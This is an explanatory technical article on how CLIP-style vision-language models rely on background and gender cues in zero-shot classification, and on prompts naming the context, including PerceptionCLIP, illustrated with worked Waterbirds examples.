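# Naming the background or gender in zero-shot prompts to make vision-language models rely less on spurious cues

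## What goes wrong when images are classified from class names alone?

A vision-language model is a neural network that turns images and texts into vectors in one shared space, where a program can measure how well they match. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Such a model can sort pictures into classes it was not trained to sort. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and the program picks the class whose text best matches the picture. This is called zero-shot classification, and it is appealing mainly because it needs no labelled examples. But the match depends on everything in the picture, including scenery and people, so the model often classifies a duck in a forest as a landbird. One simple remedy is to include the scenery or the person's gender in the texts.

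### How CLIP picks a class

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, a model made of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings. The team trained eight versions of CLIP with different image encoders, or backbones. Five of the backbones are ResNets, an older convolutional design, and the smallest of these is ResNet-50 (RN50). The other three are vision transformers called ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14.

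CLIP learned from 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that came with it. At every training step, the program took a batch of 32,768 pairs and computed the cosine similarity between every image and every text. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.) It then adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the roughly one billion wrong pairings. CLIP's only task was to learn which text goes with which image, so it was never explicitly taught what a duck is.

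Classification needs no further training. In notation close to that of An, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *PerceptionCLIP*, the score of class $y$ for image $x$, and the resulting prediction $\hat{y}$, are

$$s(y;x)=\langle \phi_I(x),\,\phi_T(\alpha(y))\rangle, \qquad \hat{y}=\arg\max_{y}\; s(y;x).$$

Here $\phi_I$ is the image encoder and $\phi_T$ the text encoder, both with outputs scaled to length 1, and $\alpha(y)$ is the text written for the class, for instance "a photo of a landbird". The angle brackets denote the inner product, which equals the cosine similarity because the vectors have length 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so a lead of 0.001 gives the same prediction as a lead of 0.1. A class-only prompt is a text that names the class and nothing else.

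Classifying images from class names alone works well on average. The best CLIP model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. This matched the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. But 76.2% is an average over all the test images, and accuracy can be much lower for some groups of images.

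### Groups, and two datasets that expose them

A contextual attribute is a property of an image that does not define the class, such as the background, a person's gender, or whether the picture is upside down. It becomes a spurious cue when it often accompanies a class and the model wrongly uses it to recognise that class. The standard example is a model using a water background to recognise waterbirds.

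Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set up the tests that most later work uses. They call each combination of a class and an attribute value a group, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The gap is the average accuracy minus the worst-group accuracy.

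For their first image dataset, Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs from a collection of North American birds and pasted them onto scenes from a separate collection of places. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training split, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. In the test split, each class appears equally often on both.

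Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training images, with 56 in the smallest group. *ExMap* (2024), which proposes a training method for such data, lists the training counts for all four groups. These counts add up to the same total and match the 95-to-5 split.

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
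| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| All | 4,795 | 5,794 |

The test split is balanced so that accuracy on waterbirds on land can be measured more precisely. At the training proportions, the split would include only about 64 of these birds, and an accuracy near 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. With 642 birds, the margin is about 4 points.

It also creates a trap, because "average accuracy" can now mean several things. Take an invented classifier that gets 98% of landbirds on land right, 80% of landbirds on water, 95% of waterbirds on water and 40% of waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues weight the four test accuracies by the groups' shares of the *training* split, which gives

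$$0.730\times 98+0.038\times 80+0.012\times 40+0.220\times 95\approx 96.0\%.$$

Counting the test images as they stand gives an average accuracy of 84.2%, and giving each group the same weight gives about 78%. The classifier and its worst-group accuracy of 40% are the same under all three weightings, but the gap between average and worst-group accuracy is 56, 44 or 38 points. Under the weighting that gives a 56-point gap, the failing group counts for so little that getting every waterbird on land wrong would lower the average by only half a point. Differences in weighting therefore don't affect comparisons of worst-group accuracy between papers, but averages and gaps are comparable only if the papers use the same weights.

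The second dataset, CelebA, consists of ordinary photographs of celebrities. The task is to classify hair colour as blond or dark, where "dark" means anything the annotators did not mark as blond. Gender is the spurious cue, so the groups are blond women, blond men, dark-haired women and dark-haired men. Of the 162,770 training images, only 1,387 show blond men, compared with 22,880 that show blond women. Researchers cannot create more photographs of blond men by combining existing images, so the imbalance remains.

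An ordinary classifier trained on these images learns the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each dataset in the standard way. Average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds, with 60.0% in the worst group, and 94.8% on CelebA, with 41.1% in the worst group.

### What class-only prompts score

Zero-shot classifiers can also do poorly on some groups, even though they never train on either dataset and so cannot have been misled by the 95-to-5 split of Waterbirds. Zhang and Ré (2022) pointed out in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* that this failure was not obvious in advance, and tested for it. With the RN50 backbone, CLIP averaged 92.2% on Waterbirds but got 36.6% in the worst group, well below the worst-group accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained on the skewed data. On CelebA, it averaged 81.9% and got 74.0% in the worst group, a gap of only 7.9 points.

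*SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same thing on five models. ALIGN and AltCLIP are other models that match images with text.

| Model | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 81.6 | 75.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 80.4 | 27.5 | 78.3 | 68.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 88.6 | 27.6 | 80.5 | 74.0 |
| ALIGN | 72.3 | 50.0 | 82.4 | 78.2 |
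| AltCLIP | 90.3 | 37.2 | 82.9 | 80.2 |

Background is clearly a bigger problem than gender. Waterbirds has two classes, so random guessing would get about 50% in every group. ViT-B/32 gets 27.5% in its worst group, which is too low to be explained by chance. A bigger backbone doesn't help that group, since ViT-L/14 has a much higher average than ViT-B/32 but the same worst-group accuracy. ALIGN has the smallest gap between average and worst-group accuracy, but partly because its average is so low.

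The two papers also report different worst-group figures for RN50, 36.6% and 41.0%, although they nominally use the same backbone and dataset. Details such as the exact wording of the prompts can change a result that much, so comparing methods within one paper is safest.

Newer models still have this problem. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of image-text pairs, and Google's SigLIP 2, a more recent model that also has two encoders but is trained with a different loss function. CLIP averaged 74.5% on Waterbirds and SigLIP 2 averaged 72.4%. Their worst-group accuracies were 51.3% and 50.9%, a difference of two or three images, and both are about what random guessing would achieve. Poor prompt wording is unlikely to be the cause, because Zaazou and Thomas averaged the text embeddings of 40 different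 templates for each class. A CLIP model with a convolutional backbone had a slightly lower worst-group accuracy of 47.2%.

A low score in one group does not by itself prove that the background is to blame. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that a drop in accuracy can reflect both reliance on the background and difficulty in telling similar classes apart. A classifier that leaned towards "landbird" for every picture would also do badly on waterbirds, whatever the background. Changing only the background while keeping the class fixed separates the two effects.

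The figures of Zaazou and Thomas allow this with a little arithmetic. Their CLIP model got 76% of landbirds right and 68% of waterbirds, and in the test split each class is half on land and half on water. If the 51.3% belonged to landbirds on water, landbirds on land would have to score about 101% to bring their class up to 76%. So it almost certainly belongs to waterbirds on land, and waterbirds on water must then be near 85%. The same class of bird loses some 33 points when the scene behind it changes from water to forest. (The two class accuracies, combined in the proportions of the test split, also give about 74%. The reported average therefore seems to count the test images as they stand, which is one reason not to read the drop from the 92.2% of 2022 to 74.5% as a decline.)

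### Real photographs

Because images of birds pasted into bamboo are unnatural, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a dataset called CounterAnimal from real wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal. They sorted the photographs by hand according to background and compared a background where CLIP does well with one where it does badly. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of polar bears on grass. Every CLIP model they tested lost accuracy on the harder backgrounds. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 fell from 69.1% to 45.6%, and its ViT-L/14 from 85.4% to 70.3%. Larger backbones lost less accuracy. Using more carefully filtered training data also helped, but using more data did not reliably improve results.

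These drops probably overstate the effect of the background. Wang and colleagues used the errors of one CLIP model to choose which backgrounds to compare, so that model was guaranteed to show a drop. More seriously, *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that a gap between the two sets of photographs remains even when the background is greyed out and the image is cropped to the animal. Some of the photographs on unusual backgrounds must therefore be harder for other reasons. Waterbirds is less open to this doubt because its backgrounds are pasted in. It is therefore useful for isolating the cause, while Wang and colleagues' dataset shows that something similar happens in photographs that aren't composites.

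### Where the association comes from

If CLIP did not learn the shortcut from Waterbirds, it presumably learned it from its training captions. An and colleagues point out that these captions typically describe the background, colour and style along with the object. For a picture captioned "a duck on a lake", the text encoder turns the whole sentence into one vector, the image encoder turns the whole picture into another, and training pulls the two together. Nothing ties the word "duck" to the part of the picture that shows the duck. Lake water also helps identify the right caption among 32,768 candidates, because captions that mention lakes often mention ducks too. Over many such pairs, training therefore moves pictures of lakes towards sentences about ducks, so a sentence that mentions only a duck can end up close to pictures of lakes.

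Captions that leave out the setting can have the same effect. Ye and colleagues describe a photo of a landbird on land, captioned "a photo of a landbird". If most landbird photos are taken on land, the model can align the phrase with the land instead of with the bird's features.

This account is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it against OpenAI's 400 million pairs, which the company has not published. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, got around this with a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, a public collection whose captions anyone can count. For each pair of words $a$ and $b$ they computed the pointwise mutual information,

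$$\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

which is high when two words share a caption more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They then generated 200,000 images, each of which showed an ImageNet object together with some other thing, and had CLIP name the object. Accuracy rose with the mutual information of the pair almost in lockstep (a correlation of 0.97), and the top and bottom 5% of pairs were 14 points apart. Because the measure divides out how common each word is, rare objects cannot explain the result.

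Pasting a small picture of an unlikely second object into a real photograph also lowered accuracy, by up to 10 points. Using a larger model barely helped. The accuracy gap between likely and unlikely pairs was 14.8 points for the smallest of four models and 13.4 for the largest. Most of this evidence concerns pairs of objects, so it applies to ducks and lakes by analogy. It is still good evidence that CLIP recognises an object less well when it appears with things that the captions seldom mention alongside it.

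What happens inside the score is easier to pin down. Zaazou and Thomas embedded cut-out objects, empty scenes and 300,000 collages of the two, and compared each collage's embedding with the sum of the embeddings of its parts. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 for CLIP ViT-B/16 and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, against 0.72 to 0.75 for networks of the same design trained on ImageNet labels. The embedding of a bird in a scene is thus roughly a bird vector plus a scene vector (more roughly for CLIP than for SigLIP 2). Up to a scaling that does not affect the order of the classes, the score then splits in two:

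$$s(y;x)\approx\langle v_{\text{bird}},t_y\rangle+\langle v_{\text{background}},t_y\rangle,$$

where $t_y$ is the embedding of the prompt for class $y$.

As an invented example, suppose a duck adds 0.15 to the score for "waterbird" and 0.13 to the score for "landbird", so that the bird alone would give the right answer. A forest background adds 0.08 to "waterbird" and 0.12 to "landbird". The totals are then 0.23 and 0.25, and the duck is classified as a landbird. A lake background adds 0.12 and 0.08 instead, so the totals are 0.27 and 0.21, and the same duck is classified as a waterbird. The forest causes an error because it raises "landbird" by 0.04 more than "waterbird", which outweighs the duck's difference of 0.02 in the other direction. Prompts that contain only class names include nothing to cancel the background's effect.

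## What changes when a prompt also names the background or the gender?

The simplest fix is to name the background in the prompt, as in "a photo of a waterbird on land". Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds then make four prompts instead of two, but the program still has to return one kind of bird. Researchers have several rules for turning the four similarities into one answer, and these rules can give different answers for the same picture.

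### Context is not class description

Menon and Vondrick, in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (2022), lengthened prompts for a different purpose. They asked GPT-3, a language model, which visual features help to distinguish each class, then used the vision-language model to check photos for those features, such as a tiger's stripes and claws. An and colleagues give "a photo of a hen, which has two legs" as an example of the resulting prompts.

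A phrase like this describes the class, so every class needs its own. A contextual attribute isn't tied to any class, so one short list of backgrounds works for all of them. "On land", for example, can follow either "landbird" or "waterbird". A class description adds evidence to look for, while a background phrase accounts for a part of the picture that shouldn't count as evidence.

What counts as context depends on the task. A river is context for a duck, but "river" is one of the ten classes in EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. When An and colleagues had GPT-4 extract contextual attributes from captions for that dataset, they told it not to propose values that overlapped with class names, giving "river" as an example. They also point out that class descriptions are hard to write for some tasks. For example, it is hard to add detail about what blond hair looks like, but easy to name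 a person's gender or age.

### Eighty templates, but no background

CLIP's developers already used more than one text per class. Radford and colleagues noticed that a bare class name can be ambiguous: ImageNet contains both cranes that lift and cranes that fly, and a "boxer" may be a dog or an athlete. Single words are also rare as captions. Putting the name into "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and combining 80 templates raised it by another 3.5. The templates include "a bad photo of a {label}" and "a sculpture of a {label}". If $\alpha_i(y)$ is the $i$-th template filled in with class $y$, the rule is

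$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_y\left\langle \phi_I(x),\frac{\bar u_y}{\lVert \bar u_y\rVert}\right\rangle,\qquad \bar u_y=\frac{1}{80}\sum_{i=1}^{80}\phi_T(\alpha_i(y)).$$

The program averages the 80 text embeddings of a class, scales the average back to length 1, and uses it as it would the embedding of a single prompt. It does the averaging only once, so classifying an image takes no more computation than with a single prompt.

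Some of these templates mention context, such as the quality of the photo or the artistic medium, but apparently not the scene. When An and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the 80 templates into contextual attributes, they had to add background to the list themselves. So there is no particular reason to expect the templates to help a model classify an image of a duck in a forest.

Radford and colleagues also used the prompt "a satellite photo of a {label}" for satellite datasets. This context is easy to know because it applies to every image in the dataset. For the same reason, naming this kind of context doesn't help distinguish images with different backgrounds, such as a duck on a lake and a duck in a forest.

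Ye and colleagues choose between templates instead of averaging them. Their method, SAGE, picks the template with the largest difference between the highest and lowest class scores, and it needs no list of backgrounds. They assume that a template that separates the classes widely is less prone to spurious cues, but a strong background could also separate them widely in the wrong direction.

### Three rules for texts that name both

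Write $a$ for a value of the contextual attribute, such as "on land", and $\mathcal{A}$ for the list of possible values. The score of a class together with an attribute is

$$s(y,a;x)=\langle \phi_I(x),\,\phi_T(\alpha(y)\oplus\alpha(a))\rangle,$$

where $\oplus$ joins the two descriptions into one text, for instance "a photo of a waterbird, on land". People describe the same context in different words, or leave it out, so An and colleagues average the embeddings of several phrasings and scale the result to length 1. For an upside-down image they use "a photo of a {label}, upside-down", a longer version of the same, and the plain prompt with no mention of orientation.

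**Conditioning on the known context.** Suppose someone has told the program the true attribute $a^*$ of the image. It then compares only the texts that contain this attribute:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_y\; s(y,a^*;x).$$

For a picture taken on land, the candidates are "a photo of a landbird, on land" and "a photo of a waterbird, on land". An and colleagues derive this comparison from probabilities. They turn the scores into $p(y\mid x,a^*)$ by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over the classes, and neither step changes how the classes rank.

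**The group prompt rule.** Without the true attribute, the program can compare every class-attribute text and keep the class of the winner:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_y\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\; s(y,a;x).$$

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* (Lu, Chai and Wang, 2025) uses this as a baseline, with four texts such as "a photo of a waterbird with a land background". The rule can give a different class from conditioning on the known context only when the highest-scoring text names the wrong background.

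*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of the group prompt rule. The method first lowers a group's score if the image looks unusual for that group compared with a small set of reference images. It then takes the highest value among the group scores and an average, for each class, of its group and class-only scores. Without the first step, this would nearly always give the same result as the group prompt rule, because an average that includes the class-only score can exceed the best group score only if the class-only score itself exceeds it.

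**Averaging over contexts.** Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, combine the texts of each class instead of letting them compete:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_y\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}} s(y,a;x).$$

They put a sentence about the scene before one about the bird ("This is a picture of a forest. This is a picture of a waterbird."), do this for every scene on the list, and average the embeddings for each bird. CLIP's ensemble rescales the average, but they don't. This matters for the formula because averaging the embeddings is the same as averaging the similarities only if the average isn't rescaled.

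The rules also differ in how a high-scoring background phrase affects them. Suppose the words "on land" raise the similarity scores of both birds' texts by the same amount. Conditioning on the known context compares two texts that both contain the words, so the increase cancels. Averaging also cancels it, because both birds' averages rise equally. The group prompt rule compares texts about land directly with texts about water, so the increase can determine the prediction.

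### A waterbird on land

An invented example shows how far the rules can come apart. The picture is of a waterbird on land. The similarities, multiplied by 100, are 26.5 for "landbird" and 26.0 for "waterbird" when the text names only the class. With the background included they are:

| | on land | on water |
|---|---|---|
| landbird | 28.0 | 23.0 |
| waterbird | 27.6 | 25.5 |

The scale of the similarity scores is realistic. In An and colleagues' test on altered ImageNet images, average similarities ranged from about 25 to 32, and texts that correctly described the alterations scored highest.

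| Rule | Landbird | Waterbird | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-only | 26.5 | 26.0 | landbird |
| Known context (land) | 28.0 | 27.6 | landbird |
| Group prompt | 28.0 | 27.6 | landbird |
| Averaging | 25.5 | 26.55 | waterbird |

Only the averaging rule classifies the bird correctly. Naming the true background narrows the landbird's lead from 0.5 to 0.4, which isn't enough to change the answer. Averaging succeeds because of the two texts about water, although both are false. "A landbird on water" has both the bird and the background wrong and scores very low, while "a waterbird on water" has the bird right and scores 2.5 higher. That difference outweighs the landbird's 0.4 lead in the other two texts. Wrongly telling the program that the bird was on water would also produce the correct answer. Three of the rules use the same four texts, so the rule for combining prompts can matter as much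 as the words added to them.

Averaging isn't always better, though. If "landbird on water" had scored 25.2 instead of 23.0, the averages would be 26.6 and 26.55, and the answer would be landbird again. Averaging can also make a correct answer wrong. For example, a landbird on land might score 28.5 as a landbird and 27.9 as a waterbird in the texts about land, and 23.5 and 25.0 in the texts about water. Conditioning on land correctly gives landbird, but the averages are 26.0 and 26.45, which give waterbird. In the original example, scaling the averaged embeddings to length 1 would reverse the result if the landbird's averaged embedding were at least about 4% shorter than the waterbird's.

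Trager and colleagues show that the three rules can't conflict when the same class scores highest in every context, because all three must then return that class. They consider this a reasonable expectation, since the object and the context in an image can normally be recognized independently of each other. The condition fails in the invented example, where landbird scores highest on land and waterbird scores highest on water. It seems likely to fail for many real Waterbirds images too, because a model that could judge the bird independently of the scene would have little trouble with the dataset.

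### Two independent causes

An and colleagues justify conditioning on context with a causal assumption. They suppose that the class $Y$ and the contextual attributes $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$ each help to produce the image $X$, and that the attributes are causally independent of the class:

$$Y\rightarrow X\leftarrow \{Z_1,\dots,Z_m\}.$$

This assumption is easy to accept for a photo's orientation, because turning a picture upside down doesn't change which animal is in it. For backgrounds, it holds in Waterbirds only in a narrow sense. The dataset's creators could paste any bird onto any scene, so neither caused the other, but they chose pairings that made the two correlated. The assumption is weaker still in ordinary wildlife photographs, because an animal's species affects where it lives, as with ducks and lakes.

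The correlation matters because of Bayes' rule, by which

$$p(y\mid x,a)\;\propto\; p(x\mid y,a)\;p(y\mid a).$$

The first factor on the right is how well the bird and the background together explain the picture. The second is how common each bird is in that setting. If class and context are independent, $p(y\mid a)$ is just $p(y)$, and learning the background does not by itself favour either bird. In the Waterbirds training split, however, landbirds outnumber waterbirds on land by 62 to 1. A classifier that conditioned perfectly on the background, using the probabilities of that split, would still lean heavily towards landbirds in a forest. This lean disappears in the balanced test split.

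CLIP's training captions presumably also mention few waterbirds on land, so CLIP may still score "a waterbird on land" too low, even though the prompt names the background. CelebA has the same problem because it contains few blond men.

The type of bird and the background can be independent across a whole collection of images and still be informative about each other within a single image. Suppose a blurry photo shows a white patch below a bird's neck, which could be either foam on water or the belly of a gull. Learning that the scene is a forest rules out foam and makes a gull more likely. This is why conditioning on context may help.

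For the opposite case, Trager and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, the embeddings of the class-attribute texts split exactly into a class vector plus a context vector if and only if the model treats class and context as independent *given the image*. The score is then a class term plus a context term, so the difference between two classes' scores is the same in every context. All three rules then agree, and naming a false background would work as well as naming the true one. Real CLIP text embeddings split this way only approximately, so the true background can help more than a false one only through the part of the embedding that doesn't split.

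### What someone has to know beforehand

The rules differ in how much information they need. Class-only prompts and the 80 templates need only the class names. The group prompt rule and averaging also need a list of the contexts that matter, so somebody must already suspect that background or gender is the problem. Conditioning on the known context needs that list plus the true context of every image to be classified. An and colleagues call labeling the context by hand impractical, and they use the true values mainly to test whether context helps. Later methods from Lu and colleagues and from Hasanebrahimi and colleagues each have one version that uses attribute labels and another that infers the attribute with CLIP.

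Each additional attribute also multiplies the number of texts. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) notes that the number of groups is the number of classes multiplied by the number of values of each attribute. The attributes An and colleagues list for ImageNet include orientation, background, quality and illumination, with 3, 4, 9 and 3 values. Together, these four would give 324 texts per class, or 324,000 for the 1,000 classes. The program can embed the texts once and store them, but An and colleagues say that storage limits how many attributes are practical. Averaging avoids this problem because the program only has to keep one averaged vector per class.

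The mix of scenes in the list also matters, because averaging gives every entry equal weight. In the example of the waterbird on land, let $w$ be the share of the weight given to texts about land, with the rest given to texts about water. Weighting the two groups equally means $w=0.5$, and conditioning on the known context means $w=1$. The landbird's lead is $0.4w-2.5(1-w)$, which is positive once $w$ is above about 0.86. A list with seven land scenes for every water scene would therefore give the wrong answer again, if all scenes of one type scored alike. PerceptionCLIP, the method of An and colleagues, also weights the contexts, but it infers the weights from each image.

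## How does PerceptionCLIP infer the context and use it?

PerceptionCLIP compares the picture with every class in every listed context, as the averaging rule does, but gives more weight to the contexts that CLIP finds in the picture. It needs no background labels and no further training. *More Context, Less Distraction* (An, 2023) presented an early version at a workshop, and a fuller version followed at the ICLR conference in 2024. The method was inspired by a neuroscience textbook's claim that the brain works out the layout of a scene before it recognises the objects in it. The calculation uses elementary probability and can be done by hand for two birds and two backgrounds.

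### Several phrasings, one score

The method starts from the score for a class and a context together, with the embeddings of several phrasings averaged. Ideally, each phrasing would count in proportion to how often people use it. Nobody knows those frequencies, so An and colleagues give a handful of phrasings equal weight. If $\alpha_k(a)$ is the $k$-th of $K$ phrasings for context $a$, the score of class $y$ in that context is

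$$s(y,a;x)=\left\langle\phi_I(x),\frac{\bar u_{y,a}}{\lVert\bar u_{y,a}\rVert}\right\rangle,\qquad \bar u_{y,a}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_T\big(\alpha(y)\oplus\alpha_k(a)\big).$$

This is the same averaging that CLIP's developers used for their 80 templates, but with a separate average for each pair of class and context. PerceptionCLIP averages different phrasings of "on land" together but keeps them separate from phrasings of "on water". If there are several attributes, it joins their descriptions with commas, as in "a photo of a dog, upright, bright", and $a$ stands for the whole combination.

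### Turning scores into probabilities

To weight the contexts, the program needs probabilities instead of similarities. An and colleagues exponentiate the scores and divide by their sum, as they do for a known context, but the sum now runs over every pair of class and context:

$$p(y,a\mid x)=\frac{e^{\lambda s(y,a;x)}}{\sum_{y'}\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda s(y',a';x)}}.$$

This is the probability that the picture shows class $y$ in context $a$. The factor $\lambda$ sets the scale of the scores. The rules of probability then supply the two quantities that the method uses. Adding up the joint probabilities over the classes gives the probability of a context, and dividing by that gives the probability of a class within the context:

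$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_{y}p(y,a\mid x),\qquad p(y\mid x,a)=\frac{e^{\lambda s(y,a;x)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\lambda s(y',a;x)}}.$$

The whole method depends on the first formula, which is only an approximation. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and that training doesn't guarantee that the formula's values behave like the true probabilities of a bird and a background. The formula also has no term for how common each combination is, so it treats waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water as equally common.

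### Why the scores need a scale

The published formulas have no $\lambda$, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. The contexts would then get nearly equal weight whatever the picture showed, and PerceptionCLIP would be almost the same as the averaging rule. In the earlier example of a waterbird on land, the four cosine similarities ranged from 0.230 to 0.280. Their exponentials range from 1.26 to 1.32, so the inferred probability that the picture was taken on land is only 0.51.

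CLIP avoids this problem by multiplying its cosine similarities by a number it learns during training. *Zero Shot Classification*, a documentation page for the OpenCLIP software, gives about 100 as the typical value. The setup instructions for An and colleagues' released code include installing OpenCLIP.

Their results also imply a scale well above 1. On ImageNet, naming the true context raised the probability of the correct class by 1.5 percentage points on average. Suppose the scores had no scale, and suppose the correct class had a perfect cosine of 1 while the other 999 classes had the worst possible cosine of −1. The correct class would then get a probability of

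$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+999\,e^{-1}}\approx 0.73\%.$$

A probability capped at 0.73% cannot rise by 1.5 points, so An and colleagues must have scaled the scores in that test. They presumably did the same in the method itself. The rest of the example uses $\lambda=100$.

### The waterbird on land, step by step

Multiplied by 100, the four scores were 28.0 for "landbird on land", 27.6 for "waterbird on land", 23.0 for "landbird on water" and 25.5 for "waterbird on water". Only the differences between them matter, so it is convenient to subtract 28.0 from each before exponentiating:

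| | on land | on water | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| landbird | 1.000 | 0.007 | 1.007 |
| waterbird | 0.670 | 0.082 | 0.752 |
| Sum | 1.670 | 0.089 | 1.759 |

Step 1 infers the context from the column sums. CLIP's probability for land, the correct background, is 1.670/1.759, or 0.95, which leaves 0.05 for water.

Step 2 compares the birds within each column. On the assumption that the scene is land, the waterbird gets 0.670/1.670, or 0.40. On the assumption that it is water, the waterbird gets 0.92. The program weights these two numbers by the context probabilities:

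$$0.95\times 0.40+0.05\times 0.92\approx 0.43.$$

The landbird gets the remaining 0.57, so the answer is landbird, which is wrong.

### Two ways to infer the context

The column sums are one of the two methods that An and colleagues offer for step 1. They call it ClassAttr, because it uses texts that name both a class and an attribute and then adds up over the classes. The alternative, PureAttr, leaves the classes out. It compares the picture with texts such as "a photo of an object, on land" and "a photo of an object, on water", and turns those scores into probabilities directly:

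$$p(a\mid x)\approx\frac{e^{\lambda s(a;x)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda s(a';x)}}.$$

PureAttr can give different weights from ClassAttr for the same picture. If the text about an object on land scored 1.0 higher than the text about an object on water (with scores multiplied by 100), the probability of land would be 0.73. Waterbird would then get 0.54 and be the predicted class. A difference of 2.0 would raise the probability of land to 0.88, and the prediction would be landbird again.

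To test how well CLIP infers contexts, An and colleagues altered half of the ImageNet test images, for example by turning them upside down or adding fog, and had CLIP decide which images they had altered. Guessing would be right half the time. Over 13 kinds of alteration, ClassAttr averaged 74.3% accuracy and PureAttr 73.8%. Fog was the easiest to detect, at 89% and 94% respectively, and brightness the hardest, at 57% and 59%. Although the averages were close, PureAttr did 14 points better on solarised images, in which the bright tones are inverted, and ClassAttr did 12 points better on elastic distortion.

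These alterations affect the whole image, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that CLIP can tell a forest from a lake. Telling those apart is probably easier, though, because forests and lakes appear in captions far more often than distortion does.

Errors in the inferred context did not seem to lower accuracy. When the team altered all the images, accuracy rose by an average of 1.16 points with the true context in the prompt and 1.17 points with the context CLIP inferred. The team used ClassAttr for their main results because it occasionally did better than the other inference method and otherwise performed similarly.

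### Trusting the inferred context less

The complete method has one more setting, a temperature $\tau$ that divides the scores in step 1 and nowhere else:

$$\hat p_\tau(a\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{y}e^{\lambda s(y,a;x)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}\sum_{y}e^{\lambda s(y,a';x)/\tau}},\qquad \hat y=\arg\max_y\sum_{a}p(y\mid x,a)\,\hat p_\tau(a\mid x).$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the context probabilities, so the most likely context gets less weight and the others get more. The temperature doesn't affect how the classes compare within each context. In the example, the waterbird still gets 0.40 on land and 0.92 on water, and only the weights of these two numbers change.

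| Temperature | Probability of land | Probability of waterbird | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.43 | landbird |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.53 | waterbird |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.58 | waterbird |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.62 | waterbird |

The answer becomes correct once the probability of land falls below about 0.81, which happens at a temperature of about 2.2. But the picture was taken on land, and CLIP had correctly given land a probability of 95%. If that probability were 100%, the waterbird would get only 0.40, less than in any row of the table. Raising the temperature corrects the answer by making a true inference count for less and giving more weight to the two texts that wrongly describe the background as water. As with the averaging rule, those texts tip the result toward the waterbird.

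Flattening can also make a correct answer wrong. In the earlier example of a landbird on land, which the averaging rule got wrong, the program gives waterbird 0.37 at temperature 1 and correctly returns landbird. At temperature 5 the two birds are almost tied, and at temperature 10 the program incorrectly returns waterbird, with 0.54.

Levine (2023), in *Enabling Calibration in the Zero Shot Inference of Large Vision Language Models*, found that CLIP's zero-shot predictions are miscalibrated, meaning that its confidence does not match how often it is right. A single temperature learned for each CLIP model worked as a correction across datasets and prompts. Levine studied class predictions, not backgrounds, but PerceptionCLIP computes its context probabilities from the same kind of scores. In ordinary zero-shot classification, a temperature changes only the confidence, because the classes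 stay in the same order. In PerceptionCLIP, it can also change the predicted class, because it changes the relative weight of contexts that favour different classes.

The measured benefit is small. With four attributes and a temperature of 3, accuracy rose from 68.59% to 68.70% on ImageNet and from 78.12% to 78.38% on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. An and colleagues found that temperatures of 3 or 5 usually worked best, and they suggest 1 when there is no reason to choose another value.

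The reported results for PerceptionCLIP use whichever temperature out of 1, 3, 5 and 10 did best on each dataset. Choosing it this way requires labelled images, which someone doing zero-shot classification normally doesn't have. On ImageNet and its variants, the temperature had so little effect that this choice can have inflated the results only slightly.

### Why temperature 1 turns two steps into one

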